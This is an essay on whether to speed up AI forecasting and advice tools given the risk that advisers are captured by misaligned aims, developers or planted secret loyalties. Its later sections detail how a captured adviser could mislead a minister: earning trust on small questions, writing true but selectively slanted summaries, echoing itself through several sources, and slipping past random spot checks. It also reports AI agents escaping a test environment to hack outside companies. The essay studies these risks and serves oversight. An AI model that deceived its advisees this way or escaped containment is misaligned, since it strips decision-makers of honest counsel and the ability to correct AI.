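# Whether to accelerate AI epistemic tools despite the risk of adviser capture

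## What AI epistemic tools are, and what it means for an adviser to be captured

An AI epistemic tool is an AI system used to help people find out what is true or decide what to do. Examples include forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers, policy-analysis software, and general chatbots when people use them for these purposes. When a decision-maker consults such a tool about what to believe or do, the tool is an AI adviser. Some researchers want to speed up the development of these tools because good advice could prevent disastrous mistakes while AI is changing the world quickly. Others worry that the advice will shape the decisions meant to keep AI under control, and that nobody can yet be sure whose interests it will serve.

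Suppose a minister has to decide whether to require a delay before an AI company releases its next model. The company has sent her a long argument that the model is safe. Her officials disagree about the argument, and a rival company is a few weeks behind. She asks the ministry's AI adviser, which runs on a model from one of the leading developers. Good advice could save her from a serious mistake, whether that is allowing the release of a dangerous model or delaying a harmless and useful one. But if the adviser has a stake in her decision, its advice may lead her to make such a mistake.

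### What the tools do

Governments already use AI for forecasting. Israel's Innovation, Science and Technology Ministry has a unit called Horizon Line, and one of its systems covers a database of more than 4,000 technologies. According to Ynet's *Inside Israel’s AI system built to predict the future* (2025), several AI agents, each set up as an expert in a field such as economics or ethics, debate a technology and produce a report with references, which human researchers then review. When the unit identified humanoid robots as a coming trend, it advised the Economy Ministry to prepare for production lines run by robots and the Welfare Ministry to explore robotic care for the elderly. The US State Department also used AI to forecast mass killings of civilians but later ended the programme, as Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) reports.

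The largest public trial of AI fact-checking is on X, the social network under the same ownership as the AI developer xAI. Volunteers there write short corrections called Community Notes, and a note appears under a post only if raters from different political sides agree that it is helpful. In 2025 X began to let AI accounts write notes too. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that these accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that 18.0% of their notes were shown publicly, compared with 8.9% of notes written by humans. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were behind half of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X’s Community Notes*. Agreement among raters is a decent sign of quality, but it does not establish that a note is true. R Street Institute also points out that X has not published who operates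 the AI accounts or which models they run on.

For policy analysis, the British civil service has a tool called Consult, built by a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When the government asks the public about a proposal, it may receive thousands of replies. Consult extracts the recurring topics and presents them in dashboards for policymakers, according to the official record of the tool, DSIT's *Consult*. The sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), announced a waiting list in July 2026 because demand exceeded capacity, with a full rollout across government planned for 2027. Even a summary of this kind affects decisions, because a minister who reads the dashboard will probably not read the replies. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes more ambitious systems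 that would do policy analysis and threat modelling (working out what could go wrong, and how) flexibly and at scale.

Conceptual questions are those that no experiment or event will settle, such as what values an AI system ought to have. The AI developer Anthropic addresses that question in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The acknowledgements credit several Claude models with feedback on drafts and, in many cases, with first-draft text. Existing models thus helped write a document that Anthropic uses to train later ones.

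These jobs differ in how easily anyone can check the work. A forecast has a ground truth, an independent way to find out whether the answer was right, because people can wait and see what happens. Conceptual work has no comparable check. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* observes that people are bad at judging in the moment whether a clarification really clarifies or is merely satisfying. The minister's question involves all of these jobs. She needs a forecast of what the model would do in the world, a check on the company's claims, a comparison of policy options and a view about how much risk is acceptable. If she orders the delay, even the forecast will be hard to check, because nobody will find out what an immediate release would have done.

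### Four things that acceleration can mean

Acceleration is deliberate work to make epistemic tools better, or more widely used, sooner than they would be otherwise. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) guesses that the speed-up might be only weeks or months for tools with an obvious market, and many months or even years for tools that the market neglects. The term covers several activities, and distinguishing them makes much of the disagreement about acceleration easier to follow.

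One approach is to make a tool more capable. Developers can collect training data (such as records of decisions that turned out to be mistakes), use more computing power, or write better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and a way of working.

Another is building tests. The line between raising ability and improving safety is blurry here because a benchmark also gives developers a target, which is why Forethought's 2024 essay groups measurement with raising ability. But some tests improve safety a great deal while adding little to ability. The same essay proposes studies in which a red team, people playing the attacker, makes an AI forecaster as subtly misleading as possible, while researchers watch whether the people taking its advice notice. Someone who fears bad advisers seems to have little reason to object to such studies.

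A better interface, a trusted brand, or a ministry that has prepared for a tool can also speed up its adoption.

Deference means accepting the tool's judgement in place of one's own. The minister could adopt an AI adviser without deferring to it, by reading its forecast next to two from human experts and giving it a third of the weight. She would be deferring if she signed whatever it recommended. Forethought calls for "appropriate trust" and counts both too little and too much trust as failures. Its later essay on automated research adds the danger of trust lock-in, in which a tool that people trusted early stays trusted without deserving it, partly because it keeps recommending itself.

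So a person can support acceleration in one sense and oppose it in another. Someone who thinks current models serve their users' interests but are mediocre will want to make them more capable. Someone who thinks they are capable, but not yet shown to serve their users' interests, will want to test that first. This person may be relaxed about adoption, but will oppose deferring to the models' advice until the results are in.

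### Capture, and what it is not

An AI adviser is captured when its advice serves its own aims, or those of its developer or a third party, instead of the aims of the person it advises. The term "adviser capture" echoes "regulatory capture", which is what economists call it when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates.

An AI system can be captured by its own aims only if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers do not write a modern AI system's aims into it line by line. They repeatedly adjust a large neural network toward outputs that score well, and they can only partly inspect why the resulting system scores well. A system that aims to help the minister may behave the same throughout training as one that has a different aim but has learned that helpful-looking answers earn high scores. Anthropic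 calls its own training methods "imperfect and imprecise". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that highly capable agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans, since power is useful for almost any objective. Such a system might treat a rule that delays new models as an obstacle to remove. Whether any present system has such aims is a contested empirical question.

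A developer can capture an adviser without any misalignment, because the system may be doing just what it was trained to do. The conflict of interest is plain if the company waiting for the minister's decision also built her adviser. In a subtler case, Anthropic acknowledges that its commercial incentive might affect the traits it brings out in Claude. A developer could also sell its influence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, warns that people may come to defer to advertising-funded systems that let the highest bidder control their biases. As one remedy, Forethought raises the possibility of a law against paying others to program their AI systems to favour you.

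The remaining route is tampering by an outsider. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI influence on government, considers malicious actors, such as foreign states, who poison a model's training data or training process. This would give the model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, planted by people, to serve a particular person or group. The developer would also be a victim, and might sincerely assure the minister that the adviser is sound.

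A wrong answer is not by itself a sign of any of this. Advisers make honest errors because they lack information or skill. They also flatter, a habit that researchers call sycophancy, because training on human approval can reward telling people what they like to hear. One way to see the difference is to imagine two ministers with the same question, one inclined to order the delay and one inclined against it. A flattering adviser agrees with each of them. An adviser making an honest error may mislead both, but its mistakes across many questions do not add up to anyone's advantage. A captured adviser pushes both ministers toward the outcome that suits whoever it serves. (It might well flatter them along the way, and from a single conversation neither minister could tell which adviser she had.)

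Another kind of failure, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment, lies between error and capture. The tool steers beliefs away from the truth without anyone detecting it, whether or not anyone intended it to. Training that rewards persuasive answers to conceptual questions could produce such a tool even though it served nobody's interests.

The distinction between honest error and capture matters because they need different remedies. Making an adviser more capable tends to reduce honest error, but it makes capture worse, because the adviser's advice becomes more convincing and earns more trust when it is sound. This is why people can disagree about whether a plan to make advisers more capable is clearly good or dangerous.

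### Why advice is an unusual point of failure

When an AI system writes faulty software, the people who have to repair it can usually see that something has broken. But bad advice can influence the people who would have to correct it. The minister may use an AI adviser to decide on the delay, the regulator may use the same adviser to judge whether the company's safety argument is good enough, and the finance ministry may use it to decide how much to spend on inspectors. These decisions are meant to be separate safeguards, so that if one fails the others still hold, but bad advice from a shared adviser could weaken all three.

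Suppose each of the three safeguards has a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others. All three then fail together one time in a thousand. Now suppose all three rely on one adviser, which has a one-in-ten chance of being captured and can defeat each of them if it is. The chance of losing all three is now at least one in ten, a hundred times higher, although no single safeguard looks weaker than before. This is correlated failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. Buying advisers from different companies helps less than it seems if the underlying models learned from the same poisoned data or share misaligned aims. Paul Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* also concerns simultaneous failures across many AI systems, rather than one system behaving badly.

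In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one reader doubts that AI advisers are really different from human ones. Technical advisers have always been somewhat misaligned with the politicians they serve, the reader argues: they exaggerate the threats in their own field and bring political biases with them, and democracies have survived. The author replies that a biased human expert could reach only a few decision-makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves, whereas an AI system could advise many more and also summarise the documents and conversations from which they might have learned better. The reader agrees that things would change if decision-makers had to defer massively to their advisers, and that sufficiently capable systems would make it very tempting to do so. They mostly disagree about how capable the systems in question are, and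 so how soon deference becomes hard to resist.

### The question in both directions

If the tools are held back, the minister still has to decide, and she may turn to a general chatbot that nobody built or tested for the purpose. Without help, she and her officials may judge poorly on a subject that changes every month. But developing the tools faster does not guarantee that she gets the good ones, and she would be least inclined to doubt advice on a large question when it comes from a polished adviser with a fine record on small questions.

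Those who favour speed argue, as *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025) does, that advanced AI will force people to make higher-stakes decisions in less time, so tools that help them think clearly should come sooner. Those who urge caution hold that making advisers more capable and more trusted, before anyone can tell a loyal one from a captured one, risks giving control over decisions about AI to a party with a stake in the outcome. People in between would speed up the tools whose answers can be checked, and would wait to defer to an adviser on anything else until there is evidence that it can be trusted.

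## The case for speeding the tools up

People who favour speed point out that hardly anyone with power over AI wants a catastrophe, so if one happens, it will probably be because people misjudged the danger. Better tools might help them judge it correctly. They also argue that a tool may be useless if it arrives a few months too late, and that habits formed early may be hard to change.

### Unforced errors

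In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden holds that most of the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, comes from unforced errors, meaning mistakes that people make without an adversary pushing them into it. The vast majority of powerful people do not want a takeover, but many of them underestimate the risk. Knowing that people would have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk would lower Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover by more than half. Finnveden makes a similar claim about human extinction, and adds that the people who do not want it could probably stop the few who might.

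Finnveden's "more than halve" allows a rough estimate of how much a good tool might help. Suppose the probability of a takeover is 10% overall, and would be below 5% if leaders judged the risk well. It must then be above 10% if they judge it badly, since 10% is the average of the two cases. A tool that raised the chance of good judgement by ten percentage points would therefore cut the risk of takeover by more than half a percentage point, which would be an enormous benefit from a software project. But Finnveden's figure is a personal judgement, and the calculation assumes that better judgement itself lowers the risk. Leaders might judge the risk well only in worlds that are safer for some other reason, such as obvious and early warning signs.

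It is also unclear how far leaders who understand a danger will act on it, and the events of 2026 give reason for doubt. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Yet the signatories conceded that competitive pressure keeps any lab from slowing down alone, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes countries as being under the same pressure. The US Treasury responded to the idea of a pause by saying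 that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also partly changed course in response to evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited faster progress and the OpenAI incident as reasons to slow down, and proposed three steps. Anthropic could take one alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but the others need the rest of the industry and foreign governments. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that the company had announced a delay to its training in November. Even so, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

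So knowing about the danger moved these people some way, but rivalry kept them from going further. Finnveden expected something like this. The 2024 essay treats races between states as a separate source of risk, but Finnveden is fairly optimistic that states would find a way to stop racing if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at, say, 20% or more.

A small model shows why beliefs might matter even to rivals. Suppose that two countries each value winning the race at 100, slowing down together at 80, losing the race at 30 and an AI takeover at 0. If either of them races, there is a probability *p* of takeover. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 65 on average if no takeover happens. One country's prospects are then as follows:

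| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows down** | 80 | 30 × (1 − *p*) |
| **It races** | 100 × (1 − *p*) | 65 × (1 − *p*) |

Leaders who put *p* at 5% will race whatever the rival does, because racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 95 to them and slowing down with it only 80. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. For leaders who put *p* at 30%, racing against a slower rival is worth only 70, so they would prefer to slow down if the rival does too, but will still race if they expect the rival to race. (The values are invented, and chosen so that the preference for slowing down together begins at Finnveden's 20%.) Better beliefs can thus make an agreement stable, but to reach one the two countries also need some way to negotiate and to check on each other. This is why Forethought's 2025 essay recommends AI tools for negotiation and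 treaty verification alongside the epistemic ones.

Even well-informed people disagree about what the rivalry with China requires. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary, and Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to help get one. Anthropic hopes that democracies will secure a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid a close race. The dispute is partly about values, but much of it is about how long the safety research will take and what China would agree to, and good forecasts could narrow the disagreement on those questions.

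None of this helps unless the adviser is honest about the risk of takeover. A misaligned system would have the most reason to mislead people about that risk, and an AI developer has money at stake in the answer. In the model, an adviser that reported a 5% risk when the evidence supported 30% would put both countries back in the prisoner's dilemma, even if it were scrupulous about everything else.

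### Getting protection in place before the danger

In a 2025 Forethought essay, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that small differences in timing matter more when AI is moving fast, because a few months can separate systems of very different ability. A small speed-up can also mean that a protective ability arrives before the danger it is meant to deal with, rather than after.

Finishing a forecasting tool sooner can make it useful without improving it, because it can warn people of a danger only if it arrives first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the news pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. A tool that could have predicted this ability some months ahead, but was due to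 reach governments in June, would have come two months too late to warn anyone. If its builders had finished it four months sooner, officials would have had two months to work out which software they depended on and prepare to repair it. The same four months would not have helped a tool due in December, which would still have arrived in August, after the announcement.

A speed-up therefore helps only when a danger appears during the time it saves. If a single danger is equally likely to appear at any time in the next three years, and the tool is due within that period, the danger has only a one-in-nine chance of appearing in the four months that a four-month speed-up saves. But if Qureshi is right that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, a tool that arrived four months sooner would be in time for ten times as many new developments as it would at the old pace.

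Society can take years to use what it already knows how to build, so there is often time to save. Qureshi gives the example of the COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. People couldn't have made a vaccine before the virus was known, but they could have had the factories and trial plans ready.

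One of the three objections Qureshi considers is that companies will build these tools anyway. Qureshi accepts this for tools with an obvious market, such as forecasters for financial trading, but there is much less money in forecasting other things or in tools for reasoning about ethics. And if people wait, the tools may not arrive until very capable AI is already here.

Another objection is that this work could also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. If it sped up the danger as much as the protection, the two would still arrive in the same order, and everyone would have less time to prepare. Qureshi replies that any extra excitement about AI would matter little next to the billions companies already invest, and that builders can choose safer projects, such as fact-checkers. This reply is convincing about excitement but less so about techniques. A method that made forecasters much better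 might also make AI systems better at planning, as Qureshi acknowledges, and a large company could copy it at once. Finnveden advises against research on training models with synthetic data (text written by other models) because it might help AI in general so much that it would do more harm than good.

The last objection is that people might use the tools to do harm. A group with better forecasts or negotiating tools than everyone else could gain an unfair advantage and, in an extreme case, seize power. Qureshi guesses that malicious actors are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or poor coordination, which the tools would reduce. Because a power grab would need only one such group, the essay also recommends distributing the tools widely.

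The ordering argument also works only if the tool is protective. If the forecaster that reached governments in February had been captured, its forecasts would have shown nothing to worry about, and governments would have had four more months to come to trust it.

### Four ways to bring a tool forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt identify four levers for accelerating a particular application of AI.

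**Data and task evaluation.** AI systems learn fastest when their attempts can be scored automatically. AlphaGo, for example, improved at Go by playing against itself. Judgement is harder to score, so someone has to create the data and the scores. Finnveden suggests using AI to produce forecasting questions in bulk. One model writes questions about tomorrow's news, another forecasts the answers, and a third reads the next day's news and scores the forecasts. For longer forecasts, Finnveden proposes "past-casting", which means training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it what happened next. This is surprisingly difficult because web pages edited after publication may give away the answer.

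A developer can make an existing model better at one job with scaffolding or post-training, but the next general model may well make that work obsolete. Finnveden considers this a strong reason to look for projects that will last. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that even a short-lived improvement can be worthwhile if it comes at a critical time or helps to produce better data. Someone who thinks the critical time has already begun should therefore worry less about obsolescence.

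As AI takes over more research, progress in each field will increasingly depend on how much computing power it gets. Finnveden can imagine AI companies working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, but can just as easily imagine them using their systems almost entirely for technical research. A few decisions by company leaders or governments could determine which happens, so it may be worth persuading them in advance.

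Advocates can reduce barriers to adoption by improving interfaces, preparing institutions and developing complementary technology, such as privacy protections. Some users will consult an AI adviser about confidential matters only if they have strong guarantees of privacy.

One group can usually take these steps on its own. Delaying a harmful application tends to require agreement among many parties, as the employees who signed the 2026 petition found. Building a forecaster requires no treaty, and Qureshi expects less resistance to it because it does not threaten any powerful company's profits. But if a group can launch a tool without anyone's consent, nobody is in a position to stop a group that has misjudged its own tool.

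Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) should already be focusing on this. They expect that share could reasonably pass half once the applications become important. Qureshi, who draws heavily on their essay, is more cautious and recommends perhaps a few hundred more people for now, because the field is immature and some projects could do harm. Neither figure comes from a calculation, and the gap between them seems to reflect different views about how easily a newcomer can tell a good project from a bad one.

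The ways to speed up the tools also differ in how much they depend on AI advisers being loyal. People can collect forecasting questions without trusting any adviser, and can later use the same questions to expose a bad one. Preparing a ministry to use an AI adviser makes sense only if a trustworthy one will be available.

### Why an early start might last

If all tools ended up equally good and equally trusted, starting early would bring only a temporary benefit. Finnveden gives several reasons to think the starting point has lasting effects, while admitting they are less solid than the argument from unforced errors.

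One reason to speed the tools up is that people accept a method more readily before they know whom it will contradict. Suppose a parliament is considering an AI system to assess the likely effects of new laws. Each party believes its own policies are sound, so each expects the system to support them and might vote for it. If the system has already produced a public assessment that embarrasses one party, that party will look for reasons to reject the system. Finnveden calls not yet knowing whom a method will contradict a "veil of ignorance", a term from philosophy. Introducing a method at this stage doesn't always help, since people who already distrust a method on some subject may suspect that a similar one will also let them down.

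Another reason is that good reasoning makes it easier to recognise good reasoning. People who can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one will choose better sources, which will help them choose well again. A 2026 Forethought essay gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of good methods that reinforced themselves. Poor reasoning also reinforces itself. The essay's examples include cults that require members to cut contact with sceptical relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

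The essay adds two feedback loops specific to AI. Text that today's models produce becomes training data for later ones, which can pick up both its errors and its accurate statements. Users also learn from early systems what to expect, and this affects what kind of system developers can sell. If people get used to advisers that flatter them, few may buy a blunt and accurate one.

Societies have ways of correcting themselves. Propaganda needs willing helpers, and the more it distorts, the more opposition it provokes. When people learn that a source is unreliable, they stop trusting it and find new ways to check. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both safeguards, because automated labour can replace the willing helpers and because AI changes the information around people and institutions much faster than they can adapt. The essay concludes that societies could well end up reasoning much better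 or much worse than they ever have.

This part of the case rests on analogy. The historical examples are all processes that reinforced themselves, and there must be many others that died out and were forgotten. Nobody has measured the strength of the loops through training data and user expectations, but the mechanisms are plausible, and they do not have to be very strong to make early work worth more than later work. Forethought's essay on automated research reaches a similar conclusion from the advantages of established tools.

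Self-reinforcement helps a captured adviser as much as a loyal one. The argument therefore supports early work on building sound tools, but early adoption only of tools that are already loyal. Finnveden would also like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

### How AI advisers might have handled COVID-19

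Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of a world with very capable AI, discussed the COVID-19 pandemic in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that also published Qureshi's essay. He went through the pandemic from beginning to end and identified the points where honest, trusted AI advice could have changed what happened.

The first opportunity came years before the outbreak. Specialists knew that severe pandemics recur, and many had named coronaviruses as a likely cause. Shulman puts the economic damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and thinks that spending $100 billion a year on prevention would have been justified. (With a one per cent chance each year of a pandemic that costly, the expected loss is $100 billion a year.)

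When the first Covid-19 patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials had a reason to play the problem down because a panic might have damaged their careers. An AI adviser to China's national leaders could have pieced together mixed reports from lower officials and forecast how an uncontrolled outbreak would hurt those leaders. The local officials could have had advisers too, and would have been safer from blame if they could show they had followed sound advice. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while faults delayed its own test. An AI adviser could have shown the president what this would do to his chances of re-election.

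Shulman also thinks governments spent far too little on vaccines. In his view, Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to manufacture them before trials had finished, deserved at least ten times as much money, and European countries that haggled over the price lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. An adviser could have pressed for challenge trials, in which researchers expose volunteers to a virus to test a vaccine quickly, and pointed out which committee or regulation was delaying them.

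In much of this story, the advice works by changing people's incentives. A politician whose risky decision goes wrong can deflect some of the blame by citing the adviser. If the public knows what the adviser recommended, a politician who ignored it will look worse. This partly answers the worry about rivalry, because nobody in the story has to become more public-spirited.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some political questions may be unanswerable however clever the adviser is. Shulman replied that some people already make better political predictions than others, so there must be something to learn. Wiblin also doubted that the public would trust the advice. Shulman pointed out that a leader can act without convincing everyone, and would need only an adviser that the leader's own people had built or checked. Wiblin's strongest objection was that an opposition party could ask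 its own adviser how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that such sabotage depends largely on voters blaming the wrong people, and that the political effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters accepted honest advice about who was responsible and changed their votes accordingly.

Shulman knows in hindsight which measures would have worked, but an adviser in January 2020 would have had to pick them out from many that would not. The reply about sabotage also depends on voters consulting an adviser that their own party might tell them to ignore. But at least some of the advice did not need hindsight. Shulman notes that people who understood the science well were more likely to believe at the time that vaccines could come much faster than before. That knowledge existed but had too little influence, and a trusted adviser could plausibly fix that kind of failure.

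Shulman calls the ability of different parties to verify that an AI adviser is honest "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". As of 2024, he thought it would be very difficult to rule out a hidden loyalty in a model supplied by another company or country. One proposed remedy is for rival political camps to train or audit their own advisers. If these advisers aim only at accurate prediction, they should reach the same answers, much as scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs. That agreement could give outsiders some reassurance. Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding, but he allows that it could instead make things much worse.

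### Whether sound advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capabilities that could begin once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that good AI advisers could help humanity avoid one. Goldhaber sets three conditions. People must trust the advisers and turn to them for advice. The advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods to find out what is true. They must also share enough of those methods for different advisers and their users to trust one another's reasoning. Under these conditions, Goldhaber expects the advisers to warn against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion if and only if it is a real danger. Humanity could then coordinate around the warning.

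Goldhaber describes two ways this might happen. In the first, almost everyone in the world has an adviser that serves their considered interests. The advisers explain what their users stand to lose, and each user learns that people everywhere are hearing much the same thing. Once a large majority knows that it is a majority, political support for the race collapses. In the second, governments and companies consult advisers about strategy. Each has a reason to sabotage its rivals' AI systems before they get too far ahead, and a misunderstanding could be disastrous. Good advisers would help them see the situation the same way and design institutions and hardware that let each side check what the others are doing.

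Advisers that are good at finding the truth would, almost by definition, give the right warning. The claims that need defending are that the advisers would be that good and that a shared warning would lead to a shared response. In the model of the two racing countries, private advice would not be enough, because a country that put the risk at 30% would still race if it expected its rival to race. Shared advice could change this, because the country might slow down if it knew that its rival had heard the same warning and believed it. It would also need to know that the rival was keeping its word, which is why Goldhaber's scenario includes means of checking.

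The 2026 petition was a small trial of the idea, with employees in place of AI advisers. More than a thousand people who build these systems told one another and the public that the race was dangerous. Some companies took steps in response to the same dangers, but the race went on. The signers were far short of the worldwide majority Goldhaber has in mind, and rival governments had not accepted their warning. Even so, the petition suggests that a shared, public warning may not be enough by itself.

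Goldhaber lists six reasons for doubt. Advisers might entrench what each user already believes. It might be too hard to confirm that their advice is wise. They might be biased, especially since AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks. Many groups will claim that their AI is truthful, and it may be difficult to tell which are right. Reliance on advisers could gradually reduce human control over decisions. And trustworthy advisers might take so much longer to build than merely clever ones that they arrive too late. Goldhaber also insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a halt to AI development or any other policy, because people have no reason to trust an answer that a developer chose in advance.

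Goldhaber's argument for speed requires more of the adviser than any of the others. Shulman's adviser could have been useful in 2020 even if it had been unreliable about AI, because the question was how to stop a virus. Goldhaber's adviser must answer honestly about whether to build more powerful AI, when its developer may profit from one answer and the adviser, if misaligned, may have its own reasons to prefer that answer.

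## The case against: how a captured adviser could steer decisions about AI

Goldhaber's plan works only if the advisers are honest about AI itself. People who oppose acceleration or want to limit it start from the possibility that they won't be. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, describes in detail what might happen then. Its author had run tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, a well-known forecast of very fast AI progress. The players must decide how persuasive AI systems are once they do every remote job better than people and make AI research a hundred times faster. The author thinks most players guess too low.

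On this view, the players go wrong because they imagine the adviser as a salesman. Customers are on their guard because they know a salesman wants something from them. But a minister who listens to an excellent adviser is acting in her own interest, and nearly everything she hears is true. The author claims that a captured AI adviser could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", such as that a trusted colleague had betrayed them, but probably not that one plus one is three.

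### From good advice to a bad decision

Suppose the minister's adviser is captured, and whoever it serves wants the company's new model released without delay. For the first year, the adviser doesn't need to mention the model, and it helps her well with other things. In the essay, a politician dismisses the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapses. The AI spends hours helping to limit the damage, and the politician learns to listen when it objects.

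That lesson is reasonable, but a good record on roads and budgets shows only that the adviser is capable. A captured adviser can be just as capable as a loyal one, and it has every reason to be accurate on questions where whoever it serves has no stake.

The adviser could mislead the minister about the delay without lying. Say the company's file contains forty test results, of which thirty-four are reassuring and six are alarming. A slanted summary could describe the thirty-four, add the two mildest of the six and leave out the other four. Every sentence would be true, so an official who checked it line by line would find nothing wrong. If the minister asked for the case against release, the adviser could give her a weak one, as happens to the politician in the essay. Its author suspects, without arguing the point at length, that persuasion will often work by this kind of selection. The opportunity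 already exists. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, observe that language models now curate the information people receive, often in place of a search engine.

A careful minister would look for a second opinion, but the politician in the essay has six sources that confirm the AI's claim, and all six trace back to the AI. Her chief of staff thinks the tests look solid after reading a shorter version of the same summary. A think tank agrees, but its analysts used the same model for their research. She also receives letters from the public calling for the release, some of which are synthetic.

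Suppose the minister starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question, and each source is right 70% of the time. If six independent sources agree, she can be more than 99% sure they are right, but if all six are repeating one source, she should be only 70% sure. Copies of the model could mislead her in this way without conspiring, since they will tend to give similar answers anyway.

Some of her officials may still distrust the adviser. One of them rereads the company's test results himself and takes three days over a briefing that his colleagues finish in an hour. The adviser is usually right, so his extra work usually makes no difference, while his colleagues get more done and win the promotions. The author expects people who distrust the AI to lose out to people who trust it on a larger scale too. By the time the adviser slants something important, those most likely to notice may have little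 influence left.

The essay ends by pointing out that people may have to be vigilant all the time against an AI that has to succeed only occasionally. Suppose the adviser makes 500 recommendations a year and slants five of them. If the minister's staff recheck a random tenth of its work, they have a 59% chance of missing all five, and they may not recognise a slanted one when they see it. They would do better to concentrate on decisions in which somebody has a large stake, such as whether to release an AI model.

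The adviser could also influence smaller, earlier decisions. In the essay, the AI lies about a human adviser, not about AI policy, and the politician then stops trusting that adviser. When a reader asked what catastrophe AI systems could cause that human advisers could not, the author gave this example and added that many decisions might be harmless individually but disastrous together. Researchers call this kind of steering "decision sabotage", and Anthropic has assessed its own models for it.

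### Three objections to the story

The author argues that government adoption of AI is already well under way, in reply to the objection that governments are slow to adopt new technology and the adviser might never get close enough to a minister to steer decisions. In January 2026 the US defence secretary announced that Grok, xAI's model, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Legislative staff use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. A Canadian leadership candidate who campaigned against AI taking people's jobs was found to be answering voters' questions with ChatGPT, though his staff may have been responsible.

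These examples show that officials use AI, but not that they let it settle important questions. Still, a captured adviser could do a lot of harm just by summarising. One reader of the essay mentions a British case in which police banned Israeli football fans from a match, citing evidence that an AI system had made up, including an earlier visit by the team that never happened. The police chief resigned. The AI presumably made an honest error, but the case shows that AI output can influence a controversial decision without being adequately checked.

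People are also stubborn, especially when accepting a belief would hurt their interests. The essay lists the main influences on what people believe, such as a source's track record, colleagues' opinions, repetition and self-interest, and argues that an AI adviser could exploit most of them. For example, it could tell the minister that early release would help her constituents and her re-election. The author regards active suspicion as the hardest obstacle for the AI, but expects few officials to make the effort to be suspicious.

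This answer is persuasive where the minister has no settled view, as on many technical questions, but less so where the advice threatens something she cares about. A minister who has built her career on AI safety won't abandon that cause because of a well-arranged summary, and the author offers little evidence that people can comfortably fit new arguments into their existing beliefs. But the argument doesn't really require the adviser to be superhumanly persuasive, because a minister who could resist any rhetoric might still find it sensible to follow the best adviser she has.

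Finally, people hurt by the lie would speak up and might expose it, but the deception could still persist. Tobacco executives maintained for a long time that smoking was safe, although others were trying to correct them. An AI adviser could also filter out the critics or summarise them uncharitably. If someone who had lost a job because of the lie complained to the politician in person, that would be one argument against many. A rival AI system might expose the deception, but only if it had the motive and the opportunity.

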